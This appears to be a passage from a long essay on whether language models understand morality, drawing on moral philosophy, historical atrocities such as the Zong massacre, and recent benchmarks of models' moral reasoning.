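A pilot need not cost much, since Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104. But researchers would learn little about moral judgment from a model that contradicts itself within three lines about the number of Jews in Galicia, so the real experiment would need a model at least as large as talkie.

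Anyone with access to Ranke-4B could ask its 1933, 1939 and 1946 versions about the same invented massacres. If the answers changed little from the 1933 version to the 1939 one but sharply from 1939 to 1946, that would suggest that something in the text of the war years had made a difference. The cause could be the reports from the camps, but it could equally be accounts of the bombing of cities, or seven years of Allied propaganda about the enemy.

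## What moral understanding requires, and how models do on tests of it

A model could condemn every invented massacre in such an experiment for the wrong reason. For example, if it condemned them because the soldiers had no written orders, it would score well until it was tested on a massacre that had been ordered in writing. To find out whether the model understands what is wrong with a massacre, researchers have to ask it to explain its judgment, and they need some idea of what a good answer would show.

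The philosopher Alison Hills offered an unusually concrete account of moral understanding in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). On her account, someone who understands why an act was wrong can follow another person's explanation and explain it in their own words. Given the reason, they can conclude that the act was wrong, and given that it was wrong, they can supply the reason. They can also do both in a similar case with a new reason and a new verdict. Sliwa quotes this account in order to attack it in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017).

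Hills thinks all six abilities are necessary, and she suspects that together they are enough, provided that the act really was wrong and q is the reason it was wrong. Without that proviso, Himmler would count as understanding a great deal, because he could explain his lesson fluently and apply it to new cases, such as the women and children digging the anti-tank ditch.

### Six questions about the Zong

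In November 1781 the crew of the Zong, a Liverpool slave ship bound for Jamaica, began throwing captive Africans into the sea, drowning about 130 over several days. The owners claimed £30 from their insurers for each of the dead, arguing that water was running short and that the crew had sacrificed part of the cargo to save the rest. A London jury found for the owners. At a later hearing the judges learned that rain had fallen before the last killings. Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, said the jury had treated the case as if the crew had thrown horses overboard. The judges allowed a new trial, which probably never took place, and nobody was charged with murder.

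Here p is the claim that the killings were wrong, and q is roughly that the crew drowned innocent people to spare the owners a loss.

| Ability | Sample question | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | A critic says the killings were wrong even if water was short, because the crew never risked their own lives in a draw. Would she make the same objection if everyone aboard had drawn lots? | Yes, because killing is always wrong. |
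| Explain it in your own words | Tell an insurance clerk what was wrong, without using "murder", "inhuman" or "tragedy". | It was a dark chapter in the history of the slave trade. |
| Get from the reason to the verdict | A ship's crew drowned 130 people who had done nothing, to spare the owners a loss. Did the crew do wrong? | It depends what the policy covered. |
| Do the same in a similar case | A mine owner could rescue eleven trapped miners, but his insurer will pay him more if they die. He leaves the shaft shut. Did he do wrong? | No, he didn't kill anybody. |
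| Get from the verdict to the reason | The killings on the Zong were wrong. Was that because it had rained? | Yes, because after the rain there was enough water. |
| Do the same in a similar case | In 1841 sailors from the wrecked ship William Brown threw passengers out of a leaking lifeboat and kept all the sailors in it. That was wrong too. Why? | They treated the passengers as cargo. |

A fluent speaker could easily give any of the answers in the last column. The first replaces the critic's objection about fairness with a different one. The question about the rain is harder than it looks because the rain took away the crew's excuse for the last killings, but the earlier drownings were just as wrong. A learner who has picked up "treated people as cargo" as the thing to say about deaths at sea will also say it about the lifeboat, where it doesn't fit because the sailors' wrong was to save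 themselves first when they owed the passengers protection.

The last two rows require abductive reasoning, which means reasoning from a fact back to its explanation. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) describes this kind of reasoning as overlooked in work on moral judgment. The paper introduces a benchmark, AMAeval, that scores the chains of moral reasoning a model writes out, because a test of verdicts alone does not measure them.

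The Zong case is famous, and law students have argued about the lifeboat case since the 1840s. A current model's training data probably includes good answers to several of these questions, so a tester would learn most from the mine case, and it would help to invent a few more like it.

### Being told why something is wrong

Hills drew up her list to explain why taking moral views on trust is unsatisfactory. In her example, Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If that is true and Eleanor believes it, she knows why eating meat is wrong. But she gets stuck when someone asks about fish, or about animals that farmers treat well, so Hills concludes that she doesn't understand why it is wrong.

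Hills's list concerns what a person can do with a reason, wherever they got it. A language model therefore need not remain in Eleanor's position, even though everything it has learned about the Zong comes from what people wrote. If it can handle the fish case, it has passed a test that Eleanor failed.

Sliwa gives a simpler explanation of Eleanor's trouble, which is that she doesn't know enough. Suppose a doctor tells two people that a friend died of small cell carcinoma. One of them is also a doctor and can now rule out several other lung cancers. The other learns less from the same words, and can rule out only very different causes, such as a car crash. Similarly, Eleanor has only a vague idea of how a farm can be cruel, whereas Mary knows about crowded stalls, early separation from the young and bad deaths. Sliwa holds that understanding why an act is wrong is knowing enough about why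 it is wrong, and that how much is enough depends on the context. Eleanor might learn enough from many weeks of conversation with Mary.

This is encouraging for language models, which are trained on more text than many weeks of conversation would contain. But Sliwa adds that someone who relies on moral advisers has to be able to tell the reliable ones from the others, and she thinks this takes some moral competence to begin with. A model trained on both Frederick Douglass and treatises defending slavery has the same problem, because it has to tell which of them is reliable.

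Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether someone can gain moral understanding by luck. Hills imagines a school that has received a batch of wildly inaccurate history books. By chance you get the one accurate copy, read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills says you understand why he was evil but don't know why, because you could so easily have read something false. Sliwa replies that nobody talks this way, and that "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why" sounds like a contradiction. Hills grants that the sentence is unusual. Sliwa answers that an unusual sentence needn't sound odd, and gives the example of a sentence about the queen wearing a hat made of pickles.

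A model can be in much the same position as that pupil. If it has read one accurate page and one denialist page about a massacre, both in a language with few websites, its correct answer may be largely due to luck. On Hills's view, that luck needn't count against the model's understanding, but on Sliwa's it would.

### Understanding without explanations

Sliwa's larger objection is that Hills's list tests how well someone talks about morality. She describes Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to what matters in the situation. When asked to explain herself, Julie shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help, and she is no good at abstract cases. She would fail by the standard of Hills's list, but Sliwa thinks it obvious that she has deep moral understanding. Julie can even advise a friend by asking questions that draw attention to what the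 friend had missed.

Sliwa's other example is George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma. Orwell watched the prisoner step aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows, and wrote that until then he had never realised what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. He presumably already knew that hanging kills people. He did not reason his way to this realisation, but he surely came to understand something.

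Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong or, more exactly, to acquire moral knowledge when the evidence is available. People can do this through reasoning, perception, imagination or emotional response, and they can be strong in one and weak in another.

Language models are close to being Julie's opposite. They are best at explaining, and Hills's list may suit them for the same reason that Sliwa thinks it unfair to Julie. But Sliwa also accepts that good explanations are excellent evidence of understanding in people, since people who can explain well also tend to see what matters. Nobody has established that this is true of models.

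### A system that nothing moves

A system might answer every question about the Zong as well as the best historian could, but have no feelings about the answers and no inclination to act on them. Such a system would understand by Hills's list, because none of the six abilities on it involves feeling or wanting anything.

Sliwa would ask whether a language model has moral knowledge. She takes knowledge to be a mental state that can guide action, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have mental states at all. If they do, their lack of feeling need not rule out moral knowledge, since she allows that someone with impaired emotional responses can compensate by reasoning. Their understanding might still have gaps. She argues that part of what makes an act wrong is what it is like to suffer it, and that someone who has never been through anything similar may be unable to appreciate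 that fully. This limit would apply to a model and to almost everyone who reads about the Zong today.

On Laura Callahan's account in "Moral Testimony: A Re-Conceived Understanding Explanation" (2018), such a system lacks part of understanding itself, because understanding a moral reason also involves feeling and motivation. Her argument draws on people who can explain perfectly well why something is wrong but give its wrongness no weight. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes a hedge fund manager like this who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price beyond what patients can afford. He agrees and can explain that this would be wrong because he couldn't justify it to the people who need the drug, but he thinks "So what" and does it anyway.

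Dishaw agrees with Callahan that the manager's understanding is defective but disagrees about what the defect is. He compares the manager with a second one who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but does it anyway because the money is too tempting. The second manager lacks only the motivation to act on his conclusion, while the first never reaches it. The first can explain why raising the price is wrong but can't infer from its wrongness what he should do, which is an intellectual failure as well as a moral one.

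A fourth possible verdict is that the unmoved system has no motives but still counts an act's wrongness as a reason against doing it whenever someone asks the system what to do. It would then pass Dishaw's test and fail Callahan's. A tester could check for this by playing the Zong's owners and asking for the most profitable way to handle a water shortage, without mentioning ethics.

Slome (2021), in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, disputes Callahan's claim that this richer kind of understanding matters especially in morals. There is also a practical reason to separate understanding from motivation. Someone trying to stop an order would need to say different things to an official who agrees that it is wrong but signs it anyway than to one who never saw the problem. If "understanding" includes being motivated, neither official understands, and we can no longer use the word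 to distinguish them.

### The facsimile problem

All of this assumes that the models' answers come from the abilities they seem to display. In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several universities published a paper in Nature on why that is hard to establish. A model may produce what reads like moral reasoning by imitating patterns in its training data, and this is hard to detect from its outputs alone. They call this the facsimile problem, as Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* compares it to a pupil copying a correct exam answer from a neighbour.

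Haas and colleagues separate moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher among them, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May thinks nearly all the praise models have received for moral expertise concerns performance. He does not believe that current systems are competent, though future ones might be.

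They first propose testing a model on cases that are unlikely to be in its training data. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child will be the son's genetic half-sibling, so the case resembles incest, but most of the reasons against incest don't apply. A model that responds as it would to incest is probably reacting to words associated with incest.

They also want testers to change one detail at a time. A competent model's judgment would depend on some details, such as whether a lie to one's wife is part of planning her surprise party, but not on others, such as whether it is Monday or Tuesday. For the Zong, a tester might change whether the crew drew lots along with the captives, which should matter, and then change the ship's name and the currency of the insurance, which should not.

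A third proposal is to ask the same question in different formats, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers depending on whether they had to pick an option or reply briefly in their own words. The last difficulty is that moral views vary between cultures, and no test design solves it. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to write evaluations for particular cultures.

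These tests are good at catching a poor facsimile of moral understanding but less useful against a good one, because no finite set of variations settles what the model would do with the next. Examiners who test people face the same limit, but they usually stop worrying about it after enough varied questions because they know roughly how people work and how much a person can memorise. They know less about models in both respects. Haas and colleagues also stress that models learn by predicting text, but this proves little by itself, since predicting people well can require understanding their reasons.

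Asking the public to judge does not solve the problem. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. On particularly hard moral questions they tended to favour the machine's justifications, although they were less likely to agree with anything they believed a machine had written. The cues that influenced them included typos and length, which have little to do with moral competence.

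### Burying the facts

Published tests rarely check whether a model can pick out the morally important facts for itself. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated models' moral abilities. All but one scored verdicts, and just under half also asked for a justification. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all gave the model a prepared case that included the morally important facts and left out the rest. By the survey's count, only one paper made models find those facts in a raw stream of information.

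Tidying matters a great deal for the atrocity record, because the people who made much of it were hiding the important facts or had no interest in them. A deportation timetable, for example, leaves the morally important facts unstated. Snoswell and colleagues also object that three quarters of the papers compared models with a reference answer, when reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. That objection has less force here, because reasonable people don't disagree about whether the Zong massacre was wrong.

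Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure how tidying up test cases affects the results. They took twelve cases from earlier studies, including one about a husband who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Six models and a group of lay people had to list the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a judgment and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without an answer key. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and several did better.

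For the second experiment, the team used twelve unpublished stories. They took out morally loaded words and left in irrelevant details. They also recruited professional moral philosophers and 586 new judges.

The results come as a number β for each model, with the lay answers fixed at zero. In this kind of analysis, the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the lay person's is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

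GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the first experiment, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −0.35 in the second, which gives 41%. Here are all six models on that task, converted in the same way:

| Model | Preferred to lay answer, tidy cases | Preferred to lay answer, buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
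| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Once the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant details, three of the six models did worse than lay people at finding them, and none still did better. Two of the three, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing the features. The models kept up with people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion in both experiments. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests leave out the hardest part of the task, which is finding the relevant facts.

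That may be right, but the differences are modest and other things also changed between the experiments. The second set of stories was new, so the models could not have seen them in training, and this alone might have lowered their scores. The comparison also favored the humans, because the team picked the best of several people's answers for each story but used only the first answer from each model. It would be fairer to say that three models did somewhat worse than the best of several human answers.

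The philosophers' answers did no better than the lay ones on any task. Moral philosophers may be no better than other people at noticing what matters in a story. Or they may be better, but judges without philosophical training couldn't see it, in which case the judges might have missed other things too.

### A reply about the marking

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) covers newer models and defends them. Seth Lazar co-authored all three studies, so he has argued both sides. The paper re-examines MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas with rubrics, written by philosophers, that list the points a good analysis should cover. An automated judge checks a model's analysis against each point. Strong models had scored about 60 to 75%, which many people considered poor.

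Zhu and Lazar objected that the philosophers had written lists of points while the models had written essays, in which a writer leaves things out on purpose. So they asked the models to write rubrics of their own for 100 of the dilemmas, and had the same judge check how many of the philosophers' points the models' rubrics contained.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its rubric | Score of its essay |
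|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

The top rows support Zhu and Lazar's case, because the models had far more relevant considerations available than their essays showed. The bottom row is a problem for their case, because Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although it wrote much worse essays. A long list of the usual considerations will probably include most of what a philosopher would write about most dilemmas, and a model may need little more than the ability to predict moral talk to produce one. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, and that organising the points into a sound argument is a different task.

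They also counted points that only one side had made, using the 100 dilemmas that looked best for the philosophers. Across eleven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models' rubrics had 5,748 such points and the philosophers' had 2,542. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and it is debatable whether these are moral considerations. Others plainly are, including 50 points about respect for dignity and 47 about humiliation or shame. The philosophers added 4 on each of these topics, which anyone judging how camp guards treated prisoners would want to consider. The philosophers more often raised general duties and the particular consequences of a case.

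Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that the marking was too strict. MoReBench told its philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Many philosophers instead combined two demands in one criterion, or added a word such as "honestly" that made a criterion harder to meet. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria and proposed new wording for those that broke the rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

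Looser criteria are bound to raise scores, so the size of the rise is hard to interpret. With the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. It seems more likely that the revised test is too easy to tell them apart than that a very small model reasons about morals nearly as well as one of the best models of early 2026. The same judge did not mark any essays written by people, so nobody knows whether a person would score higher or lower than the original 70%, as Zhu and Lazar admit.

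Zhu and Lazar's reply defeats the claim that low MoReBench scores show models to be bad at moral reasoning. But it doesn't affect Kilov and colleagues' main finding, because every MoReBench dilemma comes with the relevant facts already picked out. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model can write good rubrics and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. The obvious next step is to test models as strong as Claude Opus 4.6 on the stories in which the relevant facts are buried, and to mark people's answers in the same way.

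### Changing the wording

Hills's abilities require someone to treat like cases alike, so relabeling the options in a moral dilemma should not change their choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as calling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences, which relied on one way of presenting the options, could not be upheld.

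People are also susceptible to this. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that even professional philosophers judged some standard dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them. The reasons on each side of a dilemma are nearly balanced, so a small influence can change the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a model approves of an act (the same scale as β above). If the model would otherwise approve 49% of the time, the label raises this to 61% and reverses its usual verdict, but if it would otherwise approve 1% of the time, the label raises this only to 1.6%, which hardly anyone would notice. Sensitivity to labels on finely balanced dilemmas is therefore poor evidence about how a model would judge the Zong.

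More troublingly, a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, which Zhu and Lazar summarise, found that adding morally irrelevant emotional material shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Perpetrators' records are full of such material. Major Trapp's tears at Józefów have no bearing on whether the shooting was wrong, and neither do the vodka and the bad weather that some killers complained of. A tester could give a model accounts of the same massacre with and without a weeping commander, and check whether it judged the killing itself more leniently when the commander wept.

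### What a summary leaves out

A survivor's testimony may run for hours, and nobody has marked the parts that matter. In 2025 the historian Jan Burzlaff, of Cornell University, described using ChatGPT to summarise Holocaust testimonies. One of its summaries left out a mother who had fed her dying child drops of her own blood.

That omission may not show that ChatGPT failed to understand the recording, though most people who hear about it feel that something has gone badly wrong. A summary has to drop nearly everything, and the usual conventions favour names, dates and places. A student summarising a three-hour recording in two hundred words might list the ghetto, the camp and the year of emigration, and still think about the mother for the rest of her own life. Her summary would be as bad as ChatGPT's, but nobody would infer from it that she had failed to understand what she heard. Post-training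 that steers chatbots away from gruesome detail could also explain why ChatGPT left out the blood.

The simplest further request that would help to separate these explanations is to ask the model for the one moment in the testimony that a listener ought to hear. If it picks the mother, it left her out through a habit of summarising, and better instructions would fix that. If it picks the liberation of the camp or the importance of remembering, habit is a weaker explanation. People should also summarise the recording, with the same instructions and word limit, to show how often human summaries include her.

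A similar test could examine the "Holocaust vibe" that Todd Presner's laboratory at UCLA found in chatbots' answers. A stock moral is a problem because it would fit any testimony. Researchers could have a model summarise twenty testimonies, remove the names and places, and ask people who have watched the recordings to match each summary to its testimony. Guessing would get one right on average. If the viewers did little better, the summaries would have lost what distinguished each witness's story, even if every sentence was accurate. Audits that check facts or count moral words would miss this. Summaries written by people would have to go through the same test.

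Even a clear failure would mean different things on different accounts of understanding. Hills's six abilities start from a reason or verdict that has already been stated, and they do not include noticing. A model could therefore leave out the mother and still explain well why starving children is wrong. The omission would matter more on Sliwa's account, where part of knowing right from wrong is being struck by the right things, as Orwell was. Callahan could add that people who feel something while they listen are less likely to leave the mother out.

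Orwell's puddle also raises a difficulty for tests that bury relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Whoever writes such a test has to decide beforehand which details are relevant. For an account of a hanging, they would count the sentence, the crime and the prisoner's age as relevant, and very likely class the puddle with the weather as irrelevant.

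## Moral concern, and knowing right from wrong without it

Orwell's essay about the hanging ends with him and the other officials drinking whisky about a hundred yards from the body. He had understood something on the way to the gallows, but it didn't change what anyone did that morning. Whether he also cared about the prisoners depends on how he behaved later, and he did eventually resign from the imperial police.

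Moral concern is a lasting disposition, so one kind act or pang of pity is not enough to establish it. A person is concerned for someone if, across many situations, they tend to notice what harms or helps that individual without being told to, and treat it as a reason in its own right. They will also give up some of their other aims because of it.

When a train of prisoners is standing in a siding in July, a guard may know that the people in the wagons need water and still go on reading his newspaper. If their cries upset him, he may walk to the end of the platform, where he can't hear them. If he is obedient, he will hand in one bucket per wagon because the regulations require it, and stop when the regulations change. A concerned guard would have worried about water before the train stopped, and would look for a tap whatever the regulations were.

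Distress and concern are easy to confuse because both can lead people to help. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues found a way to separate them. Each of 44 students watched a woman called Elaine (an actress on videotape) apparently receiving painful electric shocks, and then had a chance to take her place. Some could leave if they refused, while others would have to go on watching. The team told half of the students that Elaine shared their values and interests, so that they would feel for her, and told the other half that she did not. These are the shares who offered to take the shocks:

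| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student | 91% | 82% |

Most students who thought Elaine was unlike them helped only when they could not escape the sight of her, much like the guard on the platform. Those who thought she was like them helped either way. The percentages are rough because each group had only 11 students. The result is also not entirely comforting, because the students' concern depended on whether the victim seemed similar to them.

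### Whether a moral judgment has to move anyone

Most people feel some pull towards doing what they think is right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would then expect Jones to stop protesting. Internalists explain this by holding that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, though depression, weakness of will or a stronger desire can defeat that motivation. Externalists deny that the link is necessary and hold that a judgment moves people who also have a suitable desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral. On their view, Jones's change in behaviour is predictable because nearly everyone has such a desire.

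If internalism is true, a system that sincerely judges the shootings at Babyn Yar to be wrong is moved a little by that judgment. This is reassuring only if there is a way to tell that the system is sincere.

Internalists and externalists disagree about the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments competently but doesn't care about them. Externalists say we can easily imagine such people, so they are possible. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also point to everyday examples, including psychopaths and people with depression. Internalists reply that an amoralist must be irrational, insincere, confused about what moral words mean, or using them in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense. For example, when an unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong", he means only that other people call it wrong. A system that had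 learned only to predict moral talk would use moral words in a similar way.

A harder case for internalists is a woman who has worked for 20 years to help the sick and the poor. She decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to go on, but still thinks she ought to. She is not depressed, and after 20 years it would be odd to say she doesn't know what "ought" means. Some internalists now count her judgment as sincere because her earlier judgments moved her. Tresan considers a looser version of internalism, on which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with the same content motivate people in the believer's community. One member could then be entirely unmoved and still make moral judgments.

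A chatbot that calls torture wrong might count as having a moral belief on Tresan's view, if it has beliefs and the people whose writing it learned from are its community. But internalism would then give no reason to expect the chatbot itself to do anything about torture.

### Caring about doing right and caring about the victim

The title of Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) refers to three claims that are each plausible and hard to combine. Smith puts them roughly like this:

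1. A judgment that an act is right expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges that an act is right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. Motivation takes a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and the two are distinct.

People's motives reliably follow their moral judgments. This is puzzling if a moral judgment is just a belief and beliefs cannot move anyone without a separate desire. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. Externalists deny that making a moral judgment guarantees any motivation, and McDowell denies that a separate desire is always needed. Smith tries to keep all three of the claims they deny.

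His main argument against externalists asks which desire could make a good person's motives follow her judgments even when she changes her mind about fundamental things. He thinks the externalist can offer only a general desire to do whatever is right, and that this is the wrong desire for a good person to have. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the point with the sentence "I want a sloop". It can mean that any sloop will do, or that there is one particular sloop that I want. "She wants to do what is right" has the same two readings:

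- *De dicto*: she wants it to be the case that, if an act is right, she does it.
- *De re*: there is an act that she believes is right, such as pulling a child out of a river, and she wants to do that act.

Smith's example is a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. He wants to save his wife only because he wants to do what is right and has worked out that saving her is right. Smith calls caring about nothing but rightness "a fetish or moral vice". He thinks good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love.

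Lillehammer thinks this is unfair to the desire to do right. A woman who is tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party, and for the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings. Her standing wish not to do wrong stops her from having an affair. A father who hands his son to the police for murder, knowing that the son will be executed, may act from the same wish, and it would be strange to demand that a good father directly want his son to die. Bosco (2025) also doubts that the charge of fetishism defeats externalism, while Zhang defends internalism with a new argument about what a fetish is.

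Zofia Kossak-Szczucka, a Catholic novelist in occupied Warsaw, supports Lillehammer's side better than either invented case. In August 1942 she published a leaflet saying that Polish Catholics still considered Jews enemies of Poland, and that anyone who kept silent about their murder was an accomplice to it. The next month she helped found the committee that grew into Żegota, an underground organisation that hid and supported thousands of Jews. She also wrote of pity in the leaflet, so duty was not her only motive, but it seems to have been a large part of why she helped people she disliked.

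However, a desire to do right can lead someone to do wrong if his moral judgments are mistaken. If a guard had no other moral motive, anyone who convinced him that shooting prisoners was his duty would also make him want to shoot them. In his speech at Posen, Himmler tried to convince people that such killing was their duty. A guard who also cares about the prisoners still has a reason not to shoot them, even if he has been convinced that he should. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, another externalist, thinks that a desire to be moral can develop into this kind of concern. Someone may start helping people because she wants to be moral, and later want to help them whether or not she is thinking about morality.

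### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) makes a broader claim, about minds in general. According to its orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be far better at these than any person and want only to count grains of sand. (The "more or less" allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal.)

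Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts to discover, may find this hard to accept. A mind that could solve the deepest problems in physics could presumably also discover that cruelty is wrong, and it would be odd if that discovery didn't change what it wanted.

But realism alone isn't enough to support the objection. Peter Railton and David Brink are realists and externalists, so they can agree that an agent might know every moral fact and be unmoved. The objection needs a form of realism like the one Smith held in 1994, on which what is right depends on what we would want ourselves to want if we were fully rational. A rational agent who saw that an act was right would then be motivated to do it. This requires that reason can criticise even a person's most basic desires. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says his original account of how reason does this was wrong,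 and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

Bostrom replies that his thesis concerns intelligence, which need not include everything that philosophers call reason. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom is willing to grant that, but such a man could still be excellent at planning.

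Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2022 that warnings about superintelligent machines tend to switch between two meanings of "intelligence". The machines are supposed to have the general intelligence that people have, yet be unable to ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. This is a fair complaint about some of the warnings. But a machine could ask that question, answer it by the standard of the goals it already has, and keep pursuing them. The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible, and does not imply that a system trained on human writing is equally likely to end up with any goal.

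### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and then begins to feel guilty. Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and now Jim is talking about getting his children out of slavery too. Huck's conscience tells him that this is theft. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in and meets two armed men hunting for runaways. When they ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell the truth. He says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he believes he has done wrong, but he reckons he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong.

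Jonathan Bennett's article "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) treats Huck's decision to help Jim escape slavery as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck never doubts that slavery is legitimate and has no argument for helping Jim, but he acts out of sympathy for him. In Bennett's account, Himmler also felt some sympathy for the people he was having killed, but he took it for a weakness and overruled it on principle. Bennett judges Jonathan Edwards most harshly. Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, wrote calmly about the eternal torment of the damned and apparently felt no conflict.

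The evidence about Himmler is poor. Most of it comes from his own speech, in which it suited him to present mass murder as a painful duty, and from his masseur Felix Kersten, who described Himmler's stomach cramps. Historians have found Kersten's memoirs unreliable. Major Trapp is a better-documented example of overruled sympathy, since many of his men saw him weep at Józefów, although he seems to have been following orders more than a principle.

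Bennett advises people to keep their sympathies alive and use them to check their principles, but he does not conclude that people should always follow their sympathies. For example, a mother should hand her sick child to a doctor even if the child clings to her and screams.

Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) gives Huck credit for more than squeamishness. In her reading, he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself by talking with him on the raft and hearing about his hopes and fears. Huck never puts this into words or concludes that Jim should be free. But when he finds that he can't betray Jim, he is responding to what would make the betrayal wrong. In Smith's terms, Huck cares about the right thing without caring about it under the description "right".

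Arpaly's reading fits the canoe scene well, but Huck's concern may not extend much beyond Jim. Later in the book he invents a steamboat accident, and when a woman asks whether anyone was hurt, he says no, then adds that it killed a black man. He is playing a part, so this isn't decisive. Still, concern for one person that comes from living beside him for weeks is not yet concern for strangers, and nearly all the people in the atrocity record are strangers to the reader.

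Huck is also a character in a novel, so his example shows only that concern without correct judgment is conceivable. In the case studies that Salmons used with his students, some antisemites risked their lives to save Jews, which is close enough to a real example.

### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths are the obvious candidates for people who judge right and wrong correctly but lack moral concern. Researchers usually identify them using the Psychopathy Checklist, in which an interviewer rates 20 features, such as callousness and lack of remorse, for a maximum score of 40.

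In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. He read them stories in which a schoolchild hurt somebody or damaged property, for example by hitting another child or smashing a piano. In other stories a child only broke a convention, such as a boy who wore a skirt to school. Blair then asked whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even small children usually say that hitting would still be wrong but talking in class would be fine. The psychopaths did not make this distinction, and said that breaking a convention would also be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair had expected them to say instead that permission would make hitting all right. He suspected that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules because they hoped to be released. When they explained why an act was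 wrong, they also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a test in which prisoners could no longer look good by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of 16 acts, told them that exactly eight would be wrong even if no rule prohibited them, and asked them to pick out those eight. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

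In "Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care" (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. In each dilemma somebody could prevent a greater harm by causing a smaller one. All three groups thought this less acceptable when it meant physically attacking the victim, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the other two groups'.

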